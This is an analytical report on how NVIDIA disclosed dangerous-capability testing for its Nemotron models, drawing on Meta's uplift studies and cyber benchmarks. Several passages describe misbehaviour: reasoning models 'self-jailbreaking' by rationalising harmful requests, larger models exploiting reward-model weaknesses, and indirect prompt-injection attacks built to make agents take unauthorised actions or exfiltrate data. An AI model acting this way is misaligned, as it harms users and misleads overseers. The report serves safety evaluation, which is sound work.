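Some developers were already publishing more than this. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) covers the "catastrophic risk assessments" that Anthropic had committed to in its safety policy. NVIDIA's researchers took Claude 3 Sonnet's benchmark scores from that document for their comparison table, so they knew about it.

Anthropic is a demanding standard for NVIDIA, which had not yet made any such commitment. Meta is a closer match because it also releases its weights. In August 2024, *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) reported tests of whether Llama 3 405B helped people carry out cyberattacks and whether it could hack autonomously. That November, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, published their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. In June 2024, NVIDIA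 was behind the most careful developers, whose methods were still new and changing quickly.

NVIDIA could also have argued, fairly convincingly for cyber and autonomy, that the release added little marginal risk. Nemotron-4 scored 73.2 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, against 81.7 for Llama 3 70B, which anyone could already download. It was built to handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, roughly 3,000 words, which left little room for a long task. Even compressed, it was sized for a server with eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips, so few people could run it at home.

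The argument is harder to make for biology and chemistry. Nemotron-4 scored slightly higher than Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge (78.7 against 77.2). Human annotators who compared it with a version of GPT-4 on 136 prompts preferred Nemotron-4 28% of the time and GPT-4 25% of the time, and called the rest ties. These results suggest that the model was about as capable as its rivals in general, but they don't measure hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues had released WMDP, a benchmark of such knowledge, earlier that year, and running it on both Nemotron-4 and Llama 3 would have been an easy first check. NVIDIA's documents contain neither that comparison nor an argument about marginal risk.

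### A model for training other models

NVIDIA designed the instruct and reward models to work together. The instruct model writes examples, the reward model scores them, and a developer trains a new model on the best ones. The reward model scores each example for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It doesn't give a separate score for safety, but it got 91.5 on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, so it may still favour safer answers.

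NVIDIA had already used this approach to generate over 98% of the data for Nemotron-4's own alignment training. Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller model from the French company Mistral AI, generated the first round of dialogues. NVIDIA trained an early version of Nemotron-4 on them, then used that version to generate better data for the next. The later models outperformed Mixtral by a wide margin, and NVIDIA concluded that "the teacher model does not impose a ceiling on the student."

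If a student model can surpass its teacher, a test that found Nemotron-4 safe would not have shown that models trained on its output were safe too. The risk depends largely on the data and the student. A few thousand customer-service dialogues are unlikely to teach a model virology, but they could pass on traits of Nemotron-4, such as which requests it refuses and which mistakes it makes.

NVIDIA treats the issue mainly as one of data quality. In its launch post, it advises users to check that the generated data is "suitable, safe and accurate" for their purpose, and in the model card it warns that the model may repeat toxic language and bias from its training data. Checking examples one at a time for toxic content would not reveal an ability that a student model gains from the whole dataset. NVIDIA does not discuss whether student models inherit weaknesses such as Nemotron-4's poor resistance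 to jailbreaks, and it reports no safety test of a model that another developer trained on Nemotron-4's output.

### Grades for each risk

| Risk | Step on the five-step scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 2, risk named | Both appear as examples in a content-safety category, with no capability test |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 1, no mention | Neither appears in the report or the card |
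| Cyber | 2, risk named | NVIDIA reports compliance with malware requests but did not check whether the code worked |
| Autonomy | 1, no mention | No discussion of the risk and no test |

The grade for chemical and biological weapons is generous, since it depends on a few words in an appendix. Cyber comes closest to step 3 because NVIDIA named a test and described the outcome, but the test measured whether the model would comply with requests rather than how skilled it was.

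NVIDIA considered what the model could and couldn't do autonomously, but only to make it more useful. It trained the model to decline tasks that need internet access or outside software, such as ordering a pizza, so that it would not falsely report having done them. It also trained the model on examples of function calling, which a model needs in order to use such software when a developer connects it.

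## Llama-Nemotron Ultra, April 2025

NVIDIA built its next large release, Llama-Nemotron Ultra, from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had tested for chemical, biological and cyber risks the year before. NVIDIA released Ultra on 7 April 2025, two months after joining the Seoul commitments, and followed the model card with a technical report in May.

Neither document reports the result of a dangerous-capability test or mentions Meta's tests. NVIDIA may have thought Meta's work was enough, but Ultra answers far more hard science questions correctly than the model Meta tested, so Meta's reassuring results may not hold for it.

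### How NVIDIA made it

NVIDIA first compressed Llama. Each layer of Llama has an attention part, which relates the words in a text to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. For every layer, NVIDIA trained a set of more efficient substitutes to imitate the original. Some had no attention part, and others had a feed-forward part as small as 10% of the original size. An optimisation program then picked one version of each layer, within limits on memory and speed. Where this left several feed-forward parts in a row, NVIDIA merged them into fewer, wider ones that can run in parallel. The resulting model responds 1.71 times as fast as Llama 3.1 405B and fits on one server with eight H100 chips.

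Replacing so many parts lowers a model's performance, so NVIDIA restored it with 65 billion tokens of distillation and then 88 billion tokens of further pretraining. After that, the model roughly matched Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU, a broad academic exam (88.1 against 88.6), and beat it on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems (88.4 against 86.0).

The third stage trained the model to reason, meaning to write out a long series of steps before answering. The main teacher model was DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NVIDIA had R1 solve mathematics, programming and science problems, often several times each, and trained Ultra to imitate the solutions. NVIDIA also trained Ultra on answers without reasoning, mostly from other models, so that users could switch reasoning on or off with one line in the system prompt. The full dataset has 33 million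 examples.

| Subject | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.1 million | 66.8% |
| Code | 10.1 million | 30.6% |
| Science | 709,000 | 2.1% |
| Following instructions | 56,000 | 0.17% |
| Chat | 40,000 | 0.12% |
| Safety | 31,000 | 0.10% |

For part of the science set, NVIDIA used Nemotron-4 340B to list topics in fields such as physics, biology and chemistry. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models then wrote multiple-choice questions on those topics, and R1 answered them.

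NVIDIA found that imitation could bring Ultra close to R1 but not past it, so the fourth stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Ultra generated 16 answers to each science question, and another Llama model checked whether they matched the known solution. NVIDIA removed questions that a smaller Nemotron model got right at least 75% of the time, and moved from easier questions to harder ones. This stage took about 140,000 H100 hours, or roughly ten days on the 576 chips NVIDIA used. NVIDIA gives no such figure for the other stages.

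Two short rounds of reinforcement learning completed the model, one on following detailed instructions and one on general helpfulness.

NVIDIA also released the model as it stood at the end of the second stage, after 153 billion tokens of additional training. NVIDIA describes no safety training in that period.

### Meta's chemical and biological study

Meta ran a human uplift study on Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training in relevant fields, and others had a moderate amount. The control teams could use only the internet, while the others also had a Llama 3 model with web search, code execution and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

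Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning graded each plan on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. They then used a structured process to reconcile their judgements.

Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3, including when it analysed the 405B and 70B models separately and when it analysed chemical and biological scenarios separately. It concluded that releasing the models was unlikely to increase the danger from chemical or biological attacks.

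The design was good for its time, particularly because it gave the model tools that a determined user would also have. Meta says it ran a preliminary study to decide how many participants it needed, but it doesn't publish the number, the scores or the margin of error, so readers can't tell whether the study ruled out a moderate uplift or only a very large one. Meta also doesn't say whether participants used a version of Llama 3 that would refuse some of their questions.

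The result fitted the other evidence from 2024. The review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no significant increase in risk in any study that compared access to a language model with access to the internet. But as Zhang and colleagues note, such studies typically assess one model at a time, and some earlier ones had only 8 to 10 participants. The studies are much weaker evidence about later models than about the models they tested.

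### Meta's cyber tests

The cyber work is better documented. According to *CyberSecEval 3*, 62 Meta employees took part in an uplift study, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that expertise. Each person spent an hour on a simulated hacking challenge using only the internet, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B.

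With the model's help, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference in completion was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge in either hour.

All participants worked without the model first, so any practice effect would have made the model look more helpful than it was. Meta mentions this, along with problems that could have done the opposite, such as participants hurrying to get to their next meeting. It also says that results varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects. The novice result is therefore consistent with either no uplift or a useful amount.

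Meta also tested whether the model could hack without human help. The model controlled one virtual machine and tried to carry out the stages of a ransomware attack on another with known weaknesses. Meta counts 85 runs in all, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes 23 of them to the 405B model. The model was good at finding open ports and network services, but it failed every time it tried to exploit a weakness and never gained access.

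Llama 3.1 405B did better on small, artificial exploitation puzzles, where it beat GPT-4 Turbo by over 20%. In a simulation of targeted phishing, human graders gave it 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. For the phishing test, Meta used a version trained to be helpful without refusing. The victims were also language models, which may have been easier or harder to fool than people.

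Meta tested the model's hacking ability without fine-tuning it or using chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. Meta listed this as a limitation and warned that attackers who put in more work, including by fine-tuning, might get further. The limitation is important for Ultra because NVIDIA later fine-tuned the same model to reason step by step.

### What the extra training gained

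NVIDIA's technical report includes scores for Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B on several of the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 405B | Ultra, reasoning off | Ultra, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 43.4 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 80.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 16.7 | 72.5 |
| MATH500 (competition-style mathematics) | 66.2 | 80.4 | 97.0 |
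| BFCL V2 Live (calling outside tools) | 58.7 | 73.6 | 74.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | No score given | 29.0 | 66.3 |

Llama's MATH500 score of 66.2 is slightly uncertain because NVIDIA gives 69.6 elsewhere in the same report, but the gain is large with either figure.

GPQA Diamond is the most relevant of these benchmarks to chemical and biological risk. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a quick web search won't answer them. Llama's score corresponds to about 86 correct answers and Ultra's to about 150. The model had made most of this gain by the end of supervised training, when it scored 66.4. Reinforcement learning and the short final rounds added almost ten points.

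The only direct comparison with Llama on code is HumanEval, where both models scored close to the maximum before Nvidia trained Ultra to reason. LiveCodeBench is harder and more informative, and Ultra's score on it more than doubles when a user turns on reasoning.

These benchmarks contain nothing hazardous, but they show that Ultra is much better than its base model at working through technical problems, an ability that could make it more useful to an attacker. Its improved tool use could also help an attacker, since a hacking agent has to run commands and interpret their output.

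The model's broad knowledge barely changed, judging by MMLU. NVIDIA seems to have improved the model's ability to apply its knowledge much more than it expanded that knowledge.

### Reasoning and hacking ability

Other models offer some evidence on whether that kind of improvement raises dangerous capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Lab, compares models with and without reasoning on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges:

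- Qwen-2.5-32B solved 2.5% of the challenges, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on the same foundation, solved 10%.
- Qwen-3-8B went from 0% to 5% when the testers switched on its reasoning.
- Qwen-3-32B went from 5% to 17.5%.

These increases are from one challenge to four, from none to two, and from two to seven. The samples are small, but all three comparisons show an increase.

PACEBench, a harder test in the same report, measures whether models can attack realistic systems by themselves. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0 on PACEBench and 88.8 on CyberMetric, a test of cybersecurity knowledge. With reasoning on, Qwen-3-32B's PACEBench score rose from 0 to 10, while its CyberMetric score fell from 88.8 to 88.4. A developer who tested only the Qwen model's security knowledge would have missed its improvement at attacking systems.

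Reasoning didn't always improve PACEBench scores. QwQ-32B scored zero, as did its non-reasoning relative, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41.7 with or without reasoning. No model completed the attack that required breaking through several machines in sequence, and Shanghai AI Lab judged all of them below its early-warning level for cyber risk.

Ultra was not among the models tested. Given its gains in programming and tool use, it would probably have solved more of the hacking challenges than Llama 3.1 405B. It would probably still have fallen well short of a complete attack, as stronger models did in mid-2025. These estimates are based on other companies' models, and NVIDIA could have tested Ultra directly.

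### Refusals after reasoning training

Further training can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the training data is harmless. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) used 313 plainly harmful requests to compare open-weight reasoning models with the models they were trained from. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. After training on subjects such as mathematics and code, they did so 60% to 95% of the time.

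The reasoning models could still identify harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests, they correctly labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. In many cases, though, a model answered after reasoning that the request was legitimate, for example that someone asking how to steal card details was a security professional testing a shop's defences. Yong and Bach call this "self-jailbreaking" because the user has done nothing to get round the model's safeguards.

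One of the affected models was Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, an Nvidia research model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to Ultra, which is about eight times that size.

Using R1 as a teacher may add to the problem. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that distillation from R1 made the base models less safe across the whole series it evaluated. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models trained only on R1's safe responses to harmful requests still gave some harmful answers. It traced this to flaws in R1's reasoning, such as failing to recognise a harmful request or wavering over whether to help before refusing.

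The damage seems fairly easy to repair. Yong and Bach restored refusals to over 95% in one 7-billion-parameter model by adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to its training, with little loss of reasoning ability. NVIDIA used over 31,000 safety examples for the Llama-Nemotron family, which by number alone should have been plenty for Ultra.

NVIDIA describes its safety examples in the section on training data for the mode without reasoning. If all of them were for that mode, Ultra may have learned to refuse when reasoning is off but had little or no training in refusing when it is on. A content-safety test in both modes would show whether this happened, but NVIDIA publishes none for either mode.

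### The model card, field by field

The original card on Hugging Face, NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B-v1* (2025), describes the model as a "derivative" of Llama 3.1 405B and as ready for commercial use. It lists AI agents and chatbots among the intended uses. Its only test results are for science, mathematics, programming, tool use and following instructions.

Under ethical considerations, NVIDIA calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility." It asks developers who use the model to make sure it suits their industry and to address unforeseen misuse. It refers them to the subcards for more specific information.

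The version of the card in NVIDIA's model catalogue, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B-v1*, last updated in July 2025, includes the full subcards. Its safety subcard has the same four fields as the one for Nemotron-4 340B.

| Field | NVIDIA's answer |
|---|---|
| Applications | Chat, following instructions, chatbot development, code generation, reasoning |
| Life-critical application | "None Known," with a reference to the risks listed in the explainability subcard |
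| Restrictions on use | Abide by the NVIDIA Open Model License, with Meta's Llama 3.1 licence as additional information |
| Restrictions on model and data | Limited access to data during its creation and training, compliance with dataset licences, and a note on where to download the model |

None of the four fields covers whether anyone tested the model. "None Known" refers to life-critical uses of the model, such as controlling a medical device, and doesn't mean that the model poses no known danger. The licences can forbid a harmful use, but they don't show how capable the model would be at it.

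The most useful safety information is in the explainability subcard. NVIDIA warns that the model "demonstrates weakness to alignment-breaking attacks" and is more open to jailbreaks because it was trained to follow instructions. If someone uses it as an agent without guardrails, an attacker could run code on that person's systems. NVIDIA advises users to add guardrails.

This is a frank warning, and the word "demonstrates" suggests it came from testing. NVIDIA's technical report also credits an "Evaluations and Safety" team that included Ghosh and Derczynski, from the Aegis and garak work. The team probably ran at least some content-safety tests. But NVIDIA doesn't name the attacks or give a success rate, and it reports no Aegis or garak results for Ultra. It published less about safety testing for this model than it had for Nemotron-4 340B ten months earlier.

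### Whether Meta's results carry over

There is a reasonable case for relying on Meta's tests. NVIDIA's additional training was small compared with the training of Llama 3.1, and about four-fifths of the reasoning examples were mathematics or code. Much of what a model knows about pathogens or toxic chemicals comes from its original pretraining, which Meta did. The stable MMLU score also suggests that Ultra didn't gain much general knowledge. Meta had given its test participants a library of scientific papers, so a lack of facts is unlikely to explain why Llama 3 failed to help them.

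Testing every derived model this way would also be expensive. Developers produce a great many, and most are minor adaptations. If each one needed its own six-hour planning exercise with specialist graders, few small developers could afford to release anything, and the studies would add little for a model retrained to write legal summaries.

These arguments work for the legal summariser but not very well for Ultra. The amount of additional training is a poor guide to how much it changes a model. After just 1,000 training examples, one model in Yong and Bach's study began to reason its way out of refusing, and NVIDIA's ten days of reinforcement learning accounted for much of the last ten points on GPQA. The harmless subject matter isn't much reassurance either, because a model can apply reasoning learned on mathematics and code to other subjects. If Meta's participants already had the facts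 they needed, they may have lacked help in working through problems, which is where Ultra improved most.

Meta found that Llama 3.1 did not significantly help people plan an attack, but that may not be true of a stronger model built from it, such as Ultra. If Meta had found significant help, it would have been sensible to assume that Ultra could provide it too, since NVIDIA did nothing to remove hazardous knowledge.

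Meta's chemical and biological study is still weak evidence that Ultra's uplift was modest, because Ultra shares most of its knowledge with Meta's model. The autonomous hacking test is much less useful, because Meta specifically left out the kind of changes that NVIDIA later made. Meta's two papers report no uplift or capability tests for radiological or nuclear weapons, or for forms of autonomy other than hacking.

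NVIDIA could have run a few automated tests, such as WMDP and Cybench, on both Llama 3.1 405B and Ultra instead of repeating all of Meta's testing. Meta had already published the automated parts of CyberSecEval 3. If Ultra had scored no higher than Llama, NVIDIA could have cited Meta's human studies with some confidence. Much higher scores would have shown which risks needed a closer look. NVIDIA was already comparing the two models on ordinary benchmarks, so adding these tests would have taken only modest extra work.

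NVIDIA could have made the better argument that DeepSeek-R1 was already public. Ultra scored only a little higher than R1 on GPQA (76.0 against 71.5) and almost the same on LiveCodeBench (66.3 against 65.9), so releasing it may have added little risk. However, Ultra was somewhat easier to run, because it needed eight H100 chips while R1 needed eight of the newer H200s. As with Nemotron-4 340B, NVIDIA's documents contain neither this argument nor the comparison on hazardous tasks needed to support it.

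Ultra is at step 1 (no mention) on the five-step disclosure scale for chemical and biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, and autonomy. The technical report mentions biology and chemistry only as subjects for training data. Cyber is also at step 1, but it is a closer call because NVIDIA warns about attackers running code. That warning concerns someone hijacking the model to harm its user, not the model's skill at attacking other people's systems.

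Meta's disclosure for Llama 3.1 would reach step 4 for cyber and come close to it for chemical and biological weapons, where it mainly lacks the sample size and scores. Ultra would have reached at least step 2 in both areas if NVIDIA's card had included a paragraph linking to those results and giving a reason to think they still applied.

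## Nemotron 3, December 2025 to 2026

NVIDIA pretrained all three Nemotron 3 models itself, so it could not cite another developer's tests of the base model, as it could have cited Meta's for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Only NVIDIA or outsiders with early access could have tested the Nemotron 3 models for dangerous capabilities before release.

Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Nano in December 2025, Super on 11 March 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), and Ultra on 4 June. Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, is by far the largest of the three. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it first among open-weight models from American developers.

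In the model card, NVIDIA (2026) calls Ultra "frontier-scale" and recommends it for complex agents and "high-stakes analytical workloads." The company's risk framework defines "frontier" much more narrowly. The two uses don't strictly contradict each other, but a customer reading the card would probably not guess the narrower definition.

NVIDIA's main results for Ultra cover office work, coding, reasoning, following instructions and handling long documents. None measures how much the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, or whether it could act harmfully without supervision. NVIDIA describes a good deal of safety training but reports almost no results for it.

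### Twenty-six benchmarks in five groups

The table counts each benchmark once, even where NVIDIA reports it both with and without tools. NVIDIA reports the same results in the model card for the full-precision version (NVIDIA, 2026).

| Group | Benchmarks | Some of Ultra's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic work | 9 | 56.4 on Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks), 71.9 on SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), 46.7 on GDPVal (professional assignments), 44.4 on BrowseComp (hard web searches) |
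| Reasoning and knowledge | 10 | 87.0 on GPQA (graduate-level science), 89.0 on LiveCodeBench (competition programming), 3.1 on CritPt (research-level physics) |
| Conversation | 2 | 81.7 on IFBench (precise instructions), 63.8 on Multi-Challenge (conversations with many turns) |
| Long context | 3 | 94.7 on RULER at one million tokens, 61.9 on LongBench v2 |
| Multilingual | 2 | 83.0 on MMLU-ProX (academic questions in ten languages), 83.7 on WMT24++ (translation from English) |

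The agentic benchmarks are the most relevant to cyber and autonomy risk, because Terminal Bench tests the command-line skills that a hacking agent needs. But its tasks are ordinary technical jobs that don't involve breaking into a defended system. Ultra's score is a reason to test how well the model can attack a computer, but it is weak evidence of that ability.

The card suggests that NVIDIA ran at least one evaluation without publishing the score. It mentions using software for KernelBench, a test of writing efficient code for graphics chips, but the results table has no KernelBench row. The mention could be left over from another model's card. If it isn't, this small, harmless omission shows that a missing result doesn't prove that NVIDIA skipped the test.

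NVIDIA held back two of the agentic benchmarks, PinchBench and ProfBench, during development. It ran them once, on the finished model, to check that the gains carried over to unfamiliar tasks. NVIDIA could run a cyber or biology test at the same point in the release process.

The reasoning and knowledge scores are high but uneven. Ultra scored 87.0 on GPQA, compared with 76.0 for Llama-Nemotron Ultra fourteen months earlier, probably on the same questions. Ultra also scored 570 out of 600 on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, which would have placed it between the second- and third-ranked human contestants. But it solved almost none of the physics problems in CritPt.

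NVIDIA had Ultra write up to 128 proofs for a problem, check them and refine the best, over several rounds. On one set of olympiad proofs, its total rose from 77 to 173 points out of 210 with no change to the weights. A tester who took only the first attempt would have recorded less than half of the final score, so a low score on a hazardous task means little unless the report describes how the tester elicited the answers.

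The other is a test of factual reliability, AA-Omniscience. Ultra answered 24.1% of the questions correctly but scored 78.7 for avoiding made-up answers, up from 4.8 after the first stage of fine-tuning. NVIDIA achieved this partly by rewarding the model for declining to answer when unsure. This helps users but complicates tests of hazardous knowledge. If the tester marks "I don't know" as wrong, the score can understate a cautious model's knowledge, as it can when a model refuses to answer.

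Long context has more bearing on severe harm than conversation and translation scores do, because it is useful for any long technical project, including harmful ones. Nemotron-4 340B could handle 4,096 tokens at a time, and Ultra can handle a million, enough for about a hundred scientific papers at 10,000 tokens each.

Ultra is also easier to run than expected for a model of its size. The full-precision version needs sixteen H100 chips, while a compressed version needs eight, the same number as Llama-Nemotron Ultra. The compressed version loses little performance, scoring 87.9 on GPQA and 69.7 on SWE-Bench Verified.

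### Where safety appears

The eight search terms from the Nemotron-4 section give a similar result here. The technical-report column covers the chapters on training and evaluation.

| Term | Ultra's technical report | Ultra's model card |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Absent | Absent |
| Biological | Absent, though biology is a subject of the training data | Absent |
| Chemical | Absent, though chemistry is a subject of the training data | Absent, though several datasets have "chemistry" in their names |
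| WMDP | Absent | Absent |
| Cyber | Absent | Absent, though one dataset concerns malicious code |
| Autonomy | Absent, though "autonomous" describes tasks that suit the model | Absent |
| Uplift | Absent | Absent |
| Red team | An automated method for writing prompt-injection attacks | Absent |

None of the eight terms occurs in Nano's safety subcard either. The Ultra report has an appendix with more detail on the benchmarks, and a dangerous-capability result there would change this finding. Such a result would probably appear in the main results table, though, since that table lists 26 benchmarks.

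The Ultra report describes training the model for safety with dedicated examples, a safety environment among many used for reinforcement learning, and a teacher model specialising in safety. For Nemotron-4 340B, NVIDIA had also published a chart of unsafe replies and a summary of a garak scan. Ultra's results table has no content-safety or dangerous-capability scores.

Some of the passages most relevant to autonomy aren't labelled as safety. When NVIDIA trained a specialist model to repair software, it deleted later versions of the code from the working copy and blocked commands that could fetch them from the internet, to stop the model from cheating by looking up the official fix. In training for conversation, NVIDIA saw larger models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model that graded them. A reward model that reasons before grading helped, but "substantial failure cases still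 remain."

Gaming a grader falls well short of acquiring resources or evading control, but researchers who study autonomy risk care about it because a model that looks for loopholes in training may do the same when it has real tools. NVIDIA treats the behaviour as an obstacle to good training and doesn't report how often the finished Ultra does it.

### Filtering the data and teaching refusals

NVIDIA's first safety measure applies to the training data. In Nano's safety subcard, NVIDIA reports using a guard model, a small classifier based on Google's Gemma 3, to exclude potentially harmful or illegal material. For Ultra, NVIDIA describes a similar classifier as a check on the quality of synthetic data.

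A filter like this can remove abusive text and conversations in which someone asks for help with a crime. It is much less likely to remove technical knowledge, since a content-safety classifier wouldn't normally flag a virology paper. Ultra's card lists bioRxiv, PubMed abstracts and open-access medical articles among the training sources, as expected for a general model. NVIDIA doesn't mention a separate filter for hazardous biology or chemistry. Running WMDP on the base model would give some idea of how much hazardous knowledge it has in those fields.

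NVIDIA next trained the model on examples of safe replies. It reused about 45,000 English examples from Super, in which the reply follows a policy matched to the type of request. It translated them into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese, then translated each one back and discarded those whose meaning had changed. This removed 10% to 15% of the examples in each language. After sampling, NVIDIA had about 135,000 examples, over four times as many as for the Llama-Nemotron family.

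The safety examples for Nemotron 3 also look better suited to a reasoning model. NVIDIA wrote those for Llama-Nemotron for its non-reasoning mode. For Nemotron 3, it generated reasoning as well as replies, which trains the model to reason through safety guidelines before it answers. Yong and Bach found that a small number of such examples restored refusals in a model that had learned to reason its way out of refusing, so there is a decent chance this worked for Nemotron 3.

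As with Llama-Nemotron Ultra, refusal rates with reasoning on and off would settle the matter. A breakdown by language would also help, because Nemotron 3 Ultra supports Korean, Hindi and Brazilian Portuguese, but the translated safety examples include none of them. Refusals in these three languages may carry over from the others, or they may be weaker.

### The agentic safety teacher

The newest safety work deals with indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read while working for somebody else. For instance, a company might ask its agent to summarise a support ticket that contains a hidden instruction to delete a customer's records.

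To train Ultra against such attacks, NVIDIA built a specialist model that it calls the agentic safety teacher. It is one of more than ten teachers, each trained in a different area. Ultra learned from them by writing its own answers while the relevant teacher scored every token. Leaving out some corrections for computing the scores in parallel, the score for each token is:

score = log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(Ultra's probability for the token)

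If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and Ultra gives it 0.3, the score is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes Ultra more likely to choose that token. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is about −0.69 and training makes Ultra less likely to choose it.

For the safety teacher, NVIDIA wrote realistic business tasks. In each one, the user makes a harmless request that requires the agent to look something up, and the text it finds contains a hidden instruction. The instruction tries to get the agent to use a different and more sensitive tool, one that the user's task doesn't need. NVIDIA covers four types of attack:

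- taking actions that nobody authorised
- changing data
- denial of service, which means stopping a system from working
- exfiltration, which means sending private data out

NVIDIA used its own models to make the attacks harder to resist. Super, as the attacker, rewrote each hidden instruction until Nano, as the defender, followed it. NVIDIA kept only the attacks that succeeded.

A simple program marks the agent as failing if it calls the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen settings, and as resisting otherwise. This check takes little compute and, unlike a classifier's rating of whether a reply is harmful, leaves no room for dispute. It can miss a partial success, such as an agent that calls the attacker's chosen tool with slightly different settings. The attacks worked on Nano, but they may be too weak to test a model eighteen times its size.

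This training protects the people who use Ultra. It does little to stop someone who wants to use Ultra to harm others, because that person can download the model and give it instructions directly instead of hiding them in a support ticket. A high score for resisting injections would therefore not measure how well the model could plan an intrusion.

The method required Super to write text that takes over another AI agent, which is a narrow offensive skill. NVIDIA presumably knows how often Super succeeded and how many attempts it needed. Publishing those figures would have been a small step towards a cyber-capability result for Super, though not for Ultra.

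NVIDIA doesn't give a score for the defence either. Its table of gains from the teachers covers eleven benchmarks, from software repair to instruction following, but none that tests resistance to prompt injection. NVIDIA already had an automatic judge, so it could easily have reported the share of attacks that Ultra resisted before and after the training.

In Ultra's explainability subcard, NVIDIA repeats the warning it gave for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, this time calling the model "more susceptible to prompt injection and jailbreaking." Given that warning, a company deciding whether to let Ultra read its email needs the missing number to know how often such attacks succeed.

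### The subcards, field by field

Nano's safety subcard has seven fields, compared with four for the two earlier releases.

| Field | NVIDIA's answer for Nano |
|---|---|
| Applications | Chat, following instructions, chatbot development, code generation, reasoning, customer service |
| Life-critical impact | "Not Applicable" |
| Methods for dealing with harmful data (new) | A guard model excluded potentially harmful data from training |
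| Methods for dealing with illegal content (new) | A guard model based on Gemma 3, trained on an NVIDIA content-safety dataset |
| Restrictions on use | Abide by the NVIDIA Open Model License |
| Restrictions on model and data | Limited access to data, compliance with dataset licences |
| Developed under NVIDIA's policies on data and risk (new) | "True," with a note on content-safety evaluation |

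In the last and most informative answer, NVIDIA states that it used two datasets "for content safety evaluation to ensure the safety of this model." One is its general content-safety dataset, and the other is an internal set that it describes as "specialized for minority sexuality." Because this answer appears in a field about child abuse material, the phrase probably means sexual content involving minors.

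NVIDIA evaluated Nano for content safety, and the card names the data but gives no score or passing threshold. All three new fields are about harmful content, and a developer could fill in the form truthfully without considering whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

In Ultra's explainability subcard, NVIDIA lists accuracy and two measures of speed as performance metrics. It also answers "Yes" to whether the model met "prescribed NVIDIA quality standards," without explaining what those standards require. For Super, NVIDIA gives a similar warning about untrusted inputs and adds that the model's instruction training "may degrade safety alignment."

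The bias subcard in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16* has a field for "Bias Metric (If Measured)," which lists BBQ, one of the bias benchmarks suggested in the risk framework. This shows that the format can handle measurements, and in this case the process of identifying a hazard, testing for it and reporting the test in the model card seems to work. Adding a matching field to the safety subcard, "Dangerous-capability metric (if measured)," would at least make NVIDIA write "not measured" if it had no measurement to report.

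Ultra's card is harder to reconcile with the framework, in which NVIDIA says that relevant risk-evaluation data goes into model cards. The card doesn't give a risk level, list the hazards considered, or report a score for any of them.

The card mentions the framework's V-model of paired design and test steps only to explain what developers should do when they build Ultra into a product.

### Learning from other companies' models

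NVIDIA is much more open about how it made Ultra. The card lists 226 datasets and, for most of the synthetic ones, the model that generated them. Many of the synthetic datasets came from other developers' open-weight models.

| Models | Developer | Some uses in Ultra's training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Solving mathematics, science and programming problems, carrying out command-line tasks |
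| GLM | Z.ai | Chat replies, difficult web searches |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Web searches, software repairs |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | Science questions, tool use |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Software repairs, legal and factual questions for pretraining |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Programming, code for graphics chips, checking other models' answers |

NVIDIA used 3.7 million mathematics solutions from DeepSeek models and 3.5 million programming solutions from gpt-oss-120b. The card also lists 2.1 million science examples from gpt-oss and Kimi in a single dataset. Closed models contributed too, with NVIDIA naming Gemini 3 and GPT-5 beside a third-party set of search data.

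The specialist teachers that scored Ultra's answers are separate from these developers' models. NVIDIA trained the teachers itself, often on outputs from the models in the table. It trained the science and reasoning teacher, for example, largely on outputs from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the teacher nearly matched that model on GPQA, scoring 88.5 against 89.1.

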